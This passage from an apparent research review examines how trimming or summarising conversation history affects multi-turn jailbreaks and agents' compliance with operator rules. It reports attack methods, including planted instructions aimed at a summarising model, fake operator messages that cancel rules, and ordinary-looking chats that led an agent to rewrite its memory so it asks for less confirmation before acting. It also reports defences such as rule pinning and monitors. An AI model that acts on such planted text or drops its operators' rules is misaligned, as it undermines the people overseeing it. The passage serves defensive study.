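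Removing a model's earlier replies from the history also removes its refusals. Jordan asked nine models for a mild criticism of an institution after they had refused an extreme request about a different one. The earlier refusal made five models less likely to comply, by 12 to 31 points, made no clear difference to two, and made Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to comply. For the first five, an application that drops refusals would lose some protection. These were requests for opinions, so the effect on dangerous requests may differ.

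The most direct evidence on shorter histories comes from a study of attacks. Wei and colleagues took attacks that had failed after five turns and gave them five more. Continuing with the full history raised the success rate of the X-Teaming attack by 8.8 points on average across six models. Restarting from the most promising turn raised it by 10.5 points, and restarting there with only the earlier history the attack needed raised it by 17.4. A shorter history is therefore not safer in itself. However, the attacker chose what to cut, and finding the shorter version took extra replays, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

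When a model forgets earlier turns, the attacker also still has a copy of everything it wrote. Rayhan and Jahan (2026), in *Transient Turn Injection*, describe attacks that spread a harmful aim over separate requests with no shared history, so that neither the model nor a filter receives them together. Checking the whole conversation can be a strong defence. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small model to check all the turns for manipulation before each reply, and average attack success fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. *D-Judge* (2026) instead rewords replies so that an automated attacker misjudges its progress. This lowered success rates for several attacks but made replies slower.

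Starting a new session may not remove the effects of earlier ones. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) gives an example in which 24 ordinary-looking exchanges gradually led an agent to ask for less confirmation before acting. The agent wrote the change into its memory file, where it would affect later sessions.

### Summaries as a target

Summarising is the only kind of context management that someone has attacked directly. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule early in a conversation, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. No model broke the rule when it had the full history. When a summary replaced the earlier turns, the models broke it in 30% of cases. They always obeyed when the summary kept the rule, so the failures came from summaries that left it out.

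The increase was about 50 points for a company's own rules but only 6 for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing personal data. Summaries therefore seem to threaten a developer's instructions more than a model's safety training. Keeping only the most recent turns was worse still, with violations in 38% of cases, but a method that always kept the oldest turn had none. Rules in the system message were safe as long as the application did not summarise that message.

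An attacker can make such losses more likely by planting an instruction to the summarising model in a document that the agent will read. A fixed version of this attack led to violations in 28% of cases on average, no more than summarising alone (30%). Chen then tried several wordings on three models and kept the best for each. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised violations to 65%, which Chen compares with 0% for the fixed version. But a long planted document with no such instruction had already led to violations in 40% of cases, so the wording itself added about 25 points.

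The remedy, which Chen calls pinning, is to store the rules outside the summary and put them back word for word each time. It reduced violations to 0% in the main tests and used about 47 tokens. A recent fake operator message cancelling the rules still worked in 17% of cases, or 10% when the pinned text included a statement that nothing in the conversation could override it. Any defence that consists of text has this limit, because the model can't tell for certain whether a message comes from the operator or an imitator.

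None of these studies ran Crescendo or a many-shot attack against one-sentence summaries, dropped replies or AC3, so the effect of these changes on such attacks is unknown. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) has a design that suits part of the question. It leaves jailbreak text in an agent's history or replaces it with neutral text of the same length, then counts the agent's unauthorised actions. A fuller test would run the same attackers against each version of the history, with the same number of messages and time to adapt. It would also count how many harmless tasks the model completed, since an agent that has lost its tool results can look safe only because it gets nothing done.

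In the meantime, a developer can give the model that answers a shortened history that always includes the rules, while giving a monitor the full record, including every refusal.
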